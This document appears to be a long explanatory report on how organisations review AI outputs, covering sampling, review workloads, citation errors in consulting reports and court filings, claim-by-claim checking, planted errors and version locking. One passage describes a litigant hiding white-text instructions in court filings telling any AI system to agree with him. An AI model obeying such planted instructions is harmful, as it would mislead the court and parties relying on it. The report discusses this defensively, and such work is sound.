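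Choi and colleagues suggest a better use for stated confidence. The organisation groups the outputs by confidence, then draws a random sample from every group, including the most confident one, with larger samples from larger groups. This estimates the overall error rate correctly even if the confidence figures are badly wrong, because they only decide the grouping. In simulated audits of one model with 200 checked answers, the estimates were typically off by about 2.5 percentage points, slightly better than the 2.8 or so that the standard formula gives for an ordinary random sample of 200. Taking equally large samples from every group was worse than not grouping at all, with a typical error of 4.6 points, because few answers fell into some of the groups.

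### Is the riskiest output the one most worth reviewing?

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that it often isn't. A reviewer may spend an hour on a highly suspicious answer without finding out what it should say, and could have corrected ten wrong figures in that time. They propose this formula:

review value = chance that the answer is wrong × how easily a reviewer can correct it × severity / cost of review

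Suppose one answer has an 80% chance of overstating what a scientific study found. The researchers rate such errors 0.09 for ease of correction, because the source may show that the claim goes too far without showing what the right claim would be. Their severity is 2. Another answer has a 50% chance of containing a wrong number. The right number is in the source, so the ease of correction is 1, and the severity is 1. If both answers take the same effort to review, the first scores 0.8 × 0.09 × 2 = 0.14 and the second scores 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5, so the second is reviewed first even though it is less likely to be wrong.

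Park and colleagues tried this on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. Half of the answers were wrong, and the budget allowed 144 reviews. Sorting by risk alone and sorting by review value both selected almost entirely wrong answers. But sorting by review value selected about 102 errors that a reviewer could correct using the source, compared with about 43 when sorting by risk alone.

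The result is less useful than it looks for anyone worried about serious harm. When the researchers weighted errors by severity, sorting by review value left more harm unreviewed than sorting by risk. In one run, sorting by review value put nearly all the wrong numbers on the list but none of the 60 overstated claims. No people took part, and the researchers chose the ratings for ease and severity. Their main measure also counted only corrections, whereas a real reviewer can hold back an answer without knowing the right one. For example, a pharmacist who suspects a dose is wrong can stop the nurse from giving it without working out the correct dose.

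The formula therefore makes sense for a backlog of minor errors, where the aim is to fix as many as possible. For dangerous outputs, "how easily a reviewer can correct it" should become "how much harm a reviewer can prevent", including by rejecting the output. *The Verification Shift* (2026), a University of Hong Kong publication on AI in firms, likewise recommends directing scarce expertise to the outputs where errors would do the most damage.

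### What checking costs

The effort a check takes is hard to predict, although the cost rule treats it as fixed. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article that the Kansas Press Association republished, the engineer Karen Feigh describes a "verification burden" with three parts. The first is mental effort. Writers usually know when a text is finished, but reviewers don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or when they have looked long enough. The second is time, since finding an error starts another round of correcting and checking. The third is motivation, because an hour of careful checking may turn up no errors.

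Feigh, who studies how people work with automated systems at Georgia Tech, doesn't claim that this burden cancels the benefit of AI everywhere, and the evidence is mixed. Taipei Times (2026) contrasts a field study of customer support, where an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%, with a trial in which experienced programmers became about 19% slower. The programmers used tools from early 2025, which are now far out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. The explanation for the difference may still hold, though. Support answers are standardised and easy to judge, while the programmers were changing large projects of their own, where it is harder to tell whether a change is right.

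Whether AI saves time on a particular task depends on this sum:

time saved = time to do the work without AI − time to check the draft − share of drafts that need correcting × time to correct one

Suppose a doctor needs five minutes to write a reply to a patient and two minutes to check an AI draft. If 30% of the drafts need four minutes of correction, the doctor saves an average of 1.8 minutes per reply. If 80% need it, the doctor loses an average of 12 seconds. The doctor may be tempted to get the time back by skimming each draft in half a minute, but more errors would then reach patients.

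Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing such replies would need. They used nearly all of a set of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a large rural health system to train models, and tested the drafts on much smaller sets. A program compared each AI draft, sentence by sentence, with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message, and counted what the clinician would have to delete and add.

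The best drafts reduced editing by 25% to 26%. Only about 20% of the draft from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial system in the study, matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 43% of what the clinician wanted to say. The clinician would have had to delete most of the draft and still write more than half of the reply.

That is not necessarily a failure, since even a draft by another clinician reduced the editing by only 24%. Two competent people write different replies to the same patient, and the program counted every difference as an edit. A doctor willing to send a good reply in somebody else's words would edit much less. The models are also at least a generation old.

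The study is more informative about what the drafts left out. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies. The small models that the researchers ran without special instructions or training did so in 2%, and gave a medical assessment far more often than the clinicians did. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, a Dartmouth news article on the study, describes a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and was constantly nauseous. The AI draft suggested a change in diet, while the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who only edited the dietary advice would not ask that question.

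According to the article, editing drafts may also take physicians longer than writing replies themselves. The researchers didn't measure time but plan to do so next. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that the benefit is substantial only if a doctor edits less than 30% of a draft. He also says colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

### When AI produces more than people can review

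Even if each check is quick, reviewers may have too many to do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews). The study covered 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

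When the company reached its target after ten months, it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many to review. The typical pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
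| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more in total, because the number of pull requests grew so much that 21% of the new number is well above 39% of the old one. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Both before and after, about half of all pull requests got a human approval without any comment, and the record doesn't show whether those reviewers read the code closely.

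The quality measures didn't get worse, and the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. Many of the lost reviews may never have caught much, and AI reviewers may have caught the rest. If so, the company was right to drop them. Alternatively, the damage may take longer to appear, or appear in ways the researchers couldn't measure. He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how hard the code will be to maintain, so they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They also studied only one company, which had a generous budget for AI tools. They recommend setting targets for review as well as output, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review.

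People in other fields report the same pressure, though the evidence is weaker. Most of the code reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said they had more pull requests to review, and complained about careless AI-written ones from newcomers. Tate and Yang's *'Like drinking from a firehose'* draws on a panel discussion with managers in New Zealand. According to the paper, the author of a report used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and AI has reversed these shares. Someone can now generate a plausible 50-page report in half an hour, which an expert then spends hours repairing. Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go".

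An overloaded reviewer can skim everything or read part of it carefully. Suppose a reviewer has ten hours for 200 reports, ten of which contain a serious error. The detection rates in this comparison are invented and only illustrative.

| Plan | Errors in the reports read | Detection rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim all 200 for three minutes each | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Read 60 at random for ten minutes each | 3 | 80% | 2.4 |
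| Read the 60 most doubtful for ten minutes each | 5 | 80% | 4 |

Careful reading works better than skimming here only if the organisation has a decent way of choosing which reports to read. All three plans miss more than half of the errors. If that is unacceptable, the organisation has to pay for more review or produce fewer reports.

### From a brainstorm to a drug dose

The table applies these considerations to nine common tasks. The levels are judgements, and an organisation with figures of its own should adjust them.

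| Task | What an error would do | Review it warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas for an internal brainstorm | Waste a few minutes, since colleagues discard bad ideas anyway | None beyond reading them |
| Rough translation of a foreign trade magazine for one employee | Little, unless the employee acts on it | Light post-editing at most, and a proper check of any passage before acting on it |
| Totals copied from 10,000 old invoices | Cause small losses, often by repeating the same mistake | A random sample of 300, plus every invoice above a set amount |
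| Minutes of an internal meeting | Send someone off to do the wrong task, though participants may notice | The sender checks decisions, names and deadlines against the recording |
| Product description in an online shop | Lead to returns and complaints until the shop corrects it | One person checks every factual claim against the manufacturer's data |
| Change to payment software | Charge thousands of customers wrongly before anyone notices | Automated tests, and a full review by an engineer who knows the system |
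| Ranking of job applicants | Reject people unfairly, without their knowing why | A person checks each rejection against the written criteria, and an auditor compares selection rates between groups |
| Court filing | Damage the client's case and the lawyer's reputation | A lawyer opens and reads every cited source, and checks the argument |
| Drug dose | Injure or kill a patient, possibly within hours | A qualified clinician checks every dose against the patient's record before use, and for the most dangerous drugs a second one works out the dose independently |

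A task's name doesn't always show where it belongs in the table. Brainstorming which employees to dismiss belongs much further down than brainstorming ideas for a party. Parts of a single output can also need different levels of review. In a discharge letter, the list of medicines needs the full check for drug doses, while a glance is enough for the greeting.

The level of review an output needs can also change after someone has checked it. Suppose an employee skims an AI summary of a contract for an internal meeting, and a colleague later wants to send it to the client, who will rely on it to decide whether to cancel. The first check was reasonable for the meeting, but the colleague needs a lawyer to compare the summary with the contract before sending it.

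## Which procedures catch errors that a read-through misses?

Some embarrassing AI errors of 2026 came from organisations with plenty of staff qualified to catch them. In October 2025 KPMG, one of the Big Four accounting firms, published a report on how companies use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It withdrew the report in June 2026, after UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the Financial Times that it described their use of AI wrongly (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*).

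GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, had checked all 45 of the report's citations. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, it judged five accurate. Another 28 pointed to a real source but had an altered detail, usually a paraphrased title, and 12 were too vague to trace. A wrong title does little harm if the source still supports the claim, so GPTZero also compared the 33 sources it could identify with what KPMG had used them for. Its verdicts add up as follows.

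| Citation | Source supports the claim | Supports part of it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Altered (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

A reviewer who checked only whether the citations were accurate would have passed four that did not fully support their claims and rejected eleven that did. The footnote on UBS was one of the five accurate citations, but International Accounting Bulletin reports that a UBS spokesperson called the claims about the bank "factually incorrect".

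Nobody outside KPMG knows what review the report received. According to the news site AIChief, the firm said it expects staff to follow guidelines on AI, "including human oversight to validate content and verify independent sources". GPTZero suspects that nobody checked the citations, but it sells a checking tool. Abdul Ghani, an accounting manager writing for an accountancy magazine, thinks it almost impossible that such reports went out with no review, and assumes that somebody did a vague one. The extent of AI's involvement is also unconfirmed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026).

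The other three Big Four firms have had similar trouble. Ghani reports that Deloitte Australia partly refunded a government department in October 2025 for a report with made-up citations, and that Deloitte Canada had a similar case a month later. EY Canada recalled a report on loyalty schemes in May 2026. In July the Financial Times reported false footnotes in four PwC reports. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) describes one footnote, for a survey of chief executives, that linked to a news article that never mentioned the survey, and another that still had "chatgpt.com" in its web address. The consultancy Accenture was accused in November of publishing a paper with as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies (Cawley, 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*).

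### Fabricated cases in court

Courts keep better records of such failures. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, had counted 2,334 cases involving AI-fabricated material by late November 2026. Most of these cases concern people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

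The quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of the year to 376 in the third quarter. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models and tools, so it is weak evidence that lawyers are checking more carefully. His database also includes only errors that somebody noticed, and an invented case is easier to notice than a real one cited for a point it doesn't support.

*Sounding Right, Being Wrong*, an article by the law firm RumbergerKirk, describes a lawyer who admitted that she had failed to "fully vet" her computer searches. In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), the court found that a lawyer had used generative AI throughout an appeal "without any apparent guardrails".

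In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a lawyer told Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal that he has AI research and draft a document, then verifies every citation himself. He said he had done so this time and removed all the false citations, but then made his final edits in the wrong file and submitted the AI's first draft. The court had only his word for this and referred to his "alleged citation checking". It sent the matter to the Florida Bar anyway.

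### Five checks for a citation

Hicks, writing for Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, lists four kinds of mistake in AI legal work and how to catch each. Adding a check for exact quotation gives a sequence in which the later checks generally require more knowledge.

| Check | How to do it | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look it up in a database | The JMOR petition cited a non-existent decision by the very court that received it |
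| Is the quotation exact? | Open the source and search for the words | The first brief in *Capital Standard* was full of quotations that do not exist |
| Does the source support the claim? | Read the relevant part | KPMG cited a 2019 press release, which never mentions AI, for a Japanese railway's use of AI agents |
| Is it still good law? | Use a citator, a database that tracks whether later decisions overturned a case | AI models in a test by the legal AI company Harvey sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside |
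| Does it help the client? | Ask a lawyer who knows the client and the case | The "corrected" JMOR petition asked for something the court had no power to grant |

Free software can check in seconds whether cited cases exist, but this check can miss most of the errors in a filing. In one appeal, described in an order by a Florida District Court of Appeal (2025), the opposing side counted one case that did not seem to exist, ten quotations that were not in the opinions, and nine misstated rulings. Checking that the cases existed would have exposed only one of these 20 problems.

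The corrected JMOR petition shows a limit of all these checks. Even if every citation in it was sound, it left out a line of decisions, going back to at least 1979, under which the court could not hear this kind of petition. Checking the citations in a draft cannot reveal missing ones, so someone also has to search for authority against the argument.

The same checks work outside legal work with small changes. For example, a reviewer checks whether a figure is still current rather than whether a case is still good law. KPMG's figures for Doctolib, a French medical booking company, seem to have been about three years old when the report came out.

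### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who decides what the answer should be before reading the AI's draft has something to compare the draft with. For a score or diagnosis, the reviewer records a verdict before seeing the AI's, then gives a reason for any change. For a letter or report, a short note of the expected answer is enough. For example, a doctor reads a patient's message about a swollen calf and writes "possible clot, needs seeing today" before opening a draft reply that recommends rest.

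The dermatology experiment somewhat supports this order, because wrong AI answers misled more of the physicians who saw them before making their own diagnosis.

However, a reviewer who has the right answer may still abandon it, as the trainee radiologists did when they followed misleading risk estimates. Reviewers should therefore have to write down a reason for changing a verdict. The opposite risk is that people cling to a poor first answer when the AI has a better one.

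The note takes perhaps half a minute, which is worth it for a reply about symptoms. It would only slow the work on invoice totals, because nobody can form a useful opinion about a total before looking at the invoice.

### Checking claim by claim

Reviewers who read a page from top to bottom can easily check only the claims that look odd and trust the rest. In claim-by-claim checking, the reviewer splits the text into individual claims, opens the source for each, and copies the supporting passage into a table beside the claim. A missing passage shows that the reviewer either found no support or didn't look.

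Here is how that would work for KPMG's case study of Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, using GPTZero's account of the cited press release.

| Claim | What the press release contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verbund runs the system | Verbund's venture capital unit is funding Qurrent, a Swedish startup that is developing one | Not supported |
| The system uses AI agents | An AI-powered platform, with no mention of agents | Not supported |
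| It manages household appliances and car charging | No mention of either | Not supported |

A reader who merely glanced at the press release would have found Verbund, AI and energy in it, and might have moved on.

This method ensures that reviewers look at the source, but not that they understand it. The crowd workers who checked emissions figures saw one claim and its source table on each screen, but missed most of the errors that took some understanding to spot.

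A source can also be unreliable. Hopkins, a British public-sector practitioner, describes *Arbuckle v Tanner* in the opinion piece *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*. Somebody in that case filed AI-generated court transcripts that carried a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, though she had neither written nor certified them. Opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted her. A reviewer who only compared a brief with the false transcripts would have found support for some false claims.

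Contradictions between claims need a separate check. EY Canada's report put the loyalty points market at over $200 billion, with 30% to 50% of the points unused. A few pages later it put the unused points alone at over $200 billion. A reviewer who lists every figure in one place will see the two claims side by side. Ghani says this kind of analytical review would have exposed EY's mistake, and recommends it in addition to manual source checks.

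Software can help look up citations, but a person still needs to check what it flags. GPTZero says its tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations, but acknowledges a higher rate of false alarms because the tool flags any citation it cannot verify online.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

If a tool marks the passages most likely to be wrong, reviewers can concentrate on those. Researchers from MIT and Accenture tested this with Accenture research professionals. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports 140 participants. Each had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, and could use as much or as little of the ChatGPT text provided as they liked.

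*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, gives results for three groups. The first saw plain text. The second saw probable errors in orange, with a list of omissions in blue underneath. The third saw the same two colours, plus purple for statements that were probably correct.

| | Plain text | Errors and omissions marked | Probably correct text marked too |
|---|---|---|---|
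| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time compared with plain text | – | Not statistically significant | 43% on the first task, 61% on the second |

People with plain text also missed 31% more errors than those with highlighting on the first task, and 10% more on the second.

The purple highlighting seems to have slowed people down without helping them catch more omissions. UNSW BusinessThink's *In praise of friction* quotes Renée Gosline of MIT, who worked on the trial, as later saying that such friction helped people catch more errors "without meaningfully increasing task time". This is true only of the two-colour version. Even there, each group had fewer than 50 people if the three were equal in size, so the researchers could have missed a moderate slowdown.

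The improvement on omissions is large but less impressive because the blue list told people what was missing. They still failed to address about half of the missing facts. Perhaps they considered some of them unimportant, or perhaps they stayed close to the ChatGPT draft. Their summaries were 60% to 80% identical to it.

It's also unclear how well a real tool would do, because the researchers produced the highlights partly by hand to imitate one that Accenture might build one day. The main danger is that people will check unmarked text less carefully. The researchers planted some errors in unmarked text, but their article doesn't report separately how often people caught them. An organisation that buys such a tool should measure this itself.

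The participants did not notice how much they needed the help. All three groups gave nearly the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Gosline takes this as a sign of overconfidence and advises organisations to build such aids into the process rather than leave the problem to individuals.

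### Planting errors and giving feedback

Seeded errors can be used to test reviewers before they start the job and to monitor their work afterwards. Airport security services monitor screeners this way by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. An office can do the same by mixing drafts with known errors into the queue and telling the reviewer soon after each one whether they caught the errors.

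The results also give an estimate of how many real errors got through:

estimated real errors = real errors found / share of planted errors found

Suppose a reviewer gets 1,000 real drafts and 50 containing planted errors. They catch 35 of the 50, or 70%, and find 7 real errors. The estimated total is 7 / 0.70 = 10 real errors, so about three are still in the drafts that passed. This estimate is rough because, with only 50 planted drafts, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. It will be too low if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. The organisation's own past mistakes are a good source of planted errors.

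Planting errors may improve detection as well as measure it, because errors become less rare. If 10 of the 1,000 real drafts are faulty, adding the 50 planted ones raises the share of faulty drafts from 1% to almost 6%. It may also cause more false alarms, as in the image-labelling study.

Feedback may have helped people reject wrong answers in the puzzle experiments, but it did not eliminate overconfidence among people overseeing AI agents. Those people took extra care after a visible failure, but only briefly, so small amounts of frequent feedback are probably better than an annual test.

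Planted errors must never reach a customer, so it's safest to put them in complete dummy drafts with invented clients, which nobody could send by mistake, rather than in live work.

### A second, independent reviewer

A second reviewer adds least when both people do the same kind of check, because they tend to miss the same errors. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero found hallucinated citations in papers published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference where several experts assess each paper. More peer reviewers might not have helped, because they concentrate on the quality of the research and seldom open every reference.

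A second reviewer is therefore more useful doing a different task. One reviewer can check the draft's claims against the sources, while the other looks through the sources for anything important the draft omits. If both do the same check independently, the overlap between their findings gives another estimate of how many errors they missed. For example, if one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. They have found 14 between them, so about one is left. This estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to find.

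A motive to find fault also helps. Opposing lawyers, who gain from exposing errors, did so in two of the court cases above. But an organisation shouldn't rely on an opponent to check its work. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* describes a Mississippi case in which both sides filed briefs with AI errors, and the federal judge removed all four lawyers.

### Limiting the workload

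All of these procedures fail when reviewers have too many drafts to check. A manager can set a daily limit by timing careful checks and dividing the hours available by the time each check takes. If a good check takes 12 minutes and a reviewer has four hours a day for checking, the limit is 20 drafts. Any others have to wait until the next day, because the limit achieves nothing if the organisation sends them out unchecked.

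Hopkins points out that if volume grows or some experienced reviewers leave, the check weakens, but the risk register still lists it as "human review".

A limit on daily reviews delays work, and whether it prevents errors depends on what reviewers were catching before. At the software company whose developers doubled their output, human review became less thorough without a rise in reversed changes. An organisation can test this by comparing how many planted errors its reviewers catch on days with 20 drafts and on days with 40. If there is no difference, the lower limit delays work without catching more errors.

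### Locking the approved version

If the lawyer in the JMOR case told the truth, better checking would not have kept the fake citations out of court. Hopkins considers this the real lesson of the case and recommends tying each approval to a specific version of a document.

The usual way to check that the file being sent is the one the reviewer approved is to compare hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone changes even a comma. The person who approves a document records its hash, and the person who sends it calculates the hash again. If the two codes differ, somebody has edited the document or picked up the wrong file, and it goes back to the reviewer.

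The drawback is that correcting a typo also cancels the approval. The reviewer can limit the extra work by using software to compare the two versions and checking only what changed. A matching hash is not evidence of quality, because the reviewer may have approved a text that contains mistakes.

The reviewer should also see everything the AI system saw. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, which Hopkins also describes, a man without a lawyer hid instructions in tiny white text in his court filings for any AI system to agree with him. The trick failed because the court was not using AI to decide the matter, but a clerk reading the page would have seen only blank space. Converting incoming files to plain text before use makes such instructions visible.

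### A procedure for a client report

Suppose a consulting firm uses AI to draft a 20-page report for a shoe retailer on reducing returns. The report contains about 60 factual claims. The firm could divide the review like this.

| Step | Who does it | What the firm records |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the questions that the report must answer and the likely answers, before anyone generates a draft | Retail specialist | A dated note |
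| Generate the draft, number its claims and attach a source to each | Consultant | The AI model, the instructions, the source files and the draft |
| Open every source and copy the supporting passage beside the claim | Researcher who did not work on the draft | A table of claims, passages and verdicts |
| List all figures, recalculate totals and look for contradictions | The same researcher | The list, with corrections |
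| Compare the draft with the note, look for omissions and outdated evidence, and judge whether the advice suits this client | Retail specialist | Changes to the draft, and reasons for any change of mind |
| Correct the draft | Consultant | A new version number |
| Check the corrected passages | Researcher | Updated verdicts |
| Repeat ten randomly chosen claim checks, then approve the report | Partner | The ten results, the partner's name, the time and the file's hash |
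| Compare the hash and send the report | Office manager | The hash of the file sent |

At five minutes a claim, the researcher's first pass through the sources takes five hours. The firm can schedule two such reports per researcher each week and have the other reports wait. Once a month, a quality manager adds an old report with planted errors and an invented client to the researcher's queue, and reviews the result with the researcher the same day.

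One sentence in the draft reads, "A competitor cut returns by 30% after introducing an AI sizing tool." The researcher opens the source, a press release, and finds that the competitor "expects to cut returns by up to 30%". She copies these words into the table and marks the claim as partly supported. The consultant then rewrites the sentence. The specialist had written in her note that free return shipping was probably the main cause of the problem. The draft doesn't mention shipping, so the specialist has the consultant add a section on it, which the researcher then checks.

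The partner repeats ten checks, finds no errors and approves the report at four o'clock. At half past five, the consultant decides that "expects to cut" sounds weak, changes it back to "cut" and saves the file. Before sending the report, the office manager calculates its hash, sees that it doesn't match the approved one, and returns the file to the researcher. The comparison software shows the researcher the one sentence that changed, and the press release is still beside it in the table.

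## Who can check work that is better than the reviewer's own?

The consultant who changed "expects to cut" back to "cut" was trying to improve the report but introduced an error. Every edit carries this risk, and the risk grows as AI systems improve because more of each draft is already correct. A reviewer who could not have written the draft may be unable to tell whether an edit fixes a mistake or creates one.

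### When editing makes the work worse

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks from their own professions, such as analysing a statistical test or evaluating a supplier's contract. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Some participants worked alone, and the rest had a chatbot running one of 13 language models of different ages and sizes. Experts with over five years' experience in the field graded the work from 0 to 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the $15 payment.

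For the tasks that involved only analysis and writing, Merali also had the models answer on their own, and the experts graded these answers by the same criteria. Professionals working without AI averaged 3.52.

| Model | Grade of the AI's own answers | Grade of professionals using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | About 3.3 to 3.7 | About 4.3 |
| Strongest | About 5 to 6 | About 4.3 |

The AI's own answers gained about half a point for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, but the professionals' grades stayed the same whichever model they used. Merali concludes that people improve weak AI work and make strong AI work worse.

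That goes a little beyond the data, because the participants did not start from the answers in the middle column. They could ask the chatbot whatever they liked, and some may never have seen a draft worth a 6 because they asked for help with one paragraph or described the task badly. Whether people spoiled a good draft or never got one, their work was worse than the model could have produced alone, but editing less would fix only the first problem. Fixing the second requires learning how to ask for a good draft.

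For HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, physicians tried to improve finished AI answers. They improved on those from OpenAI's September 2024 models but not on those from its April 2025 models. The scoring may have counted against them, though, because a physician who shortens an answer can lose rubric points even if the patient would understand it better.

In *Editing with AI* (2025), Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, either from scratch or by revising drafts from GPT-4o. When revising, the surgeons made 63 deletions, 43 additions and 27 corrections. Other surgeons in the group, who did not know how each answer was written, rated the answers based on AI drafts as more accurate, more complete and less harmful than those written from scratch. The better ratings may be due entirely to the AI, because nobody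 rated the original drafts, and the surgeons left 110 of 144 drafts unchanged when they could edit the text directly.

Some of the surgeons' corrections mattered. One draft said that no needle goes into the eye during the operation, which is false. Another told patients to fast for six hours, when two are enough under local anaesthetic. The surgeons could correct these errors without being better writers than GPT-4o. They did not correct everything they disagreed with. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing the head, but he left in the advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

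An organisation that wants to learn from its reviewers' edits therefore can't count each one as an error caught. *Actionable Feedback* (2026) uses an AI system to classify clinicians' edits to hospital discharge summaries, and the system's instructions include a warning that an edit may introduce a new error, add information that the patient's notes don't support, or only change the style.

Suppose a reviewer fixes 60% of faulty outputs and spoils 4% of sound ones. The same reviewer can improve one model's outputs overall and make the next model's worse.

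| Faulty outputs in 1,000 | Fixed | Sound outputs spoiled | Faulty after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |

With the older model, the review removes almost half of the errors. With the better one, it adds eight. The break-even point is:

AI error rate = share of sound outputs spoiled / (share of faulty outputs fixed + share of sound outputs spoiled)

= 4% / (60% + 4%) = 6.25%

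Below that rate, the reviewer does more harm than good, at least if all errors are equally serious. If the 30 fixed outputs had wrong doses and the 38 spoiled ones only have a wrong clinic address, the review is still worth having.

Older research fits this pattern. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were largest on decisions, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. The combination usually beat both when people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

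Later experiments, including Merali's, mostly agree about the case where the AI is better. In another, members of the public who judged photographs of moles with an AI's help were less accurate than the AI alone.

A well-known 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had seemed more hopeful, because people who discussed questions with a language model did better than both the model and people working alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. Many participants seem to have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. This works only as long as reviewers know answers that the model gets wrong, and newer models get fewer wrong.

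But a reviewer can still contribute knowledge of the patient's circumstances. One of the Indian surgeons pointed out that a patient from a village may swim in a well and a patient from a city in a pool, which changes the advice about swimming after surgery. Even a model that contains all of ophthalmology lacks this information about a particular patient unless someone provides it.

### When checking is easier than producing

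A reviewer doesn't always need to be able to do the work to check it. Few people can quickly find two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do. Similarly, a ward manager who couldn't write a monthly rota that obeys forty rules can check one produced by software against each rule. It is much harder to check whether the rota is the cheapest possible, because that depends on all the rotas the software didn't propose.

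Mathematics has gone furthest in automating the checking. If someone writes a proof in a formal language, a proof checker (a program such as Lean) can verify that each step follows from the earlier ones. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so people can rely on proofs they couldn't have found themselves.

A proof-checking program such as Lean can't confirm that a formal statement means what people think it means. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because none of these are negative. Someone who forgets this may write a valid proof of a different claim from the one they intended. A mathematician still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but that may be one page even when the proof runs to hundreds.

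Software tests work similarly, but with weaker guarantees. Suppose a shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and an AI system writes the code. Tests with orders of $40 and $60 both pass, but the code may still charge for delivery on an order of exactly $50. To add the missing test, someone has to know what the shop promised, but not how to program. If the AI system also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

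Advice, strategy and research plans have no such test. If a consultant's AI-drafted report recommends closing a factory, the results may take years to appear, and nobody will see what would have happened had the factory stayed open. A reviewer can check the report's figures and sources, but the recommendation can be wrong even if they are all correct.

To measure judgement of this kind, researchers have to use a substitute for the right answer. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had AI systems write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what scientists in the same fields published in 2026. The systems matched the scientists in their broad directions but fell far behind in the concrete approaches. This method measures how closely the proposals resemble what scientists did next, so a brilliant idea that no scientist had would score badly.

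Still, people can sometimes recognise work that they could not have produced, even without a mechanical test. Merali's graders gave the best AI answers about 6 out of 7, far above what professionals scored when working unaided in their own fields. We can't tell from the grades alone whether the graders recognised better work or were impressed by its polish.

### Looking things up after seeing the AI's answer

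A reviewer who can't judge an output directly can question the AI about it or do some research. Recchia and colleagues tested both with questions meant to be too hard for the participants. The two-choice questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew the AI was right most of the time but not always. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

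In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, before and after a conversation with GPT-3.5. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%. They would have reached 75% by accepting the AI's original answer every time.

The researchers had half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This was meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to give it more weight. It made no clear difference overall, but these participants were right more often when the AI was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Still, a reviewer can try the idea with little effort by asking for the best case against an output before deciding on it.

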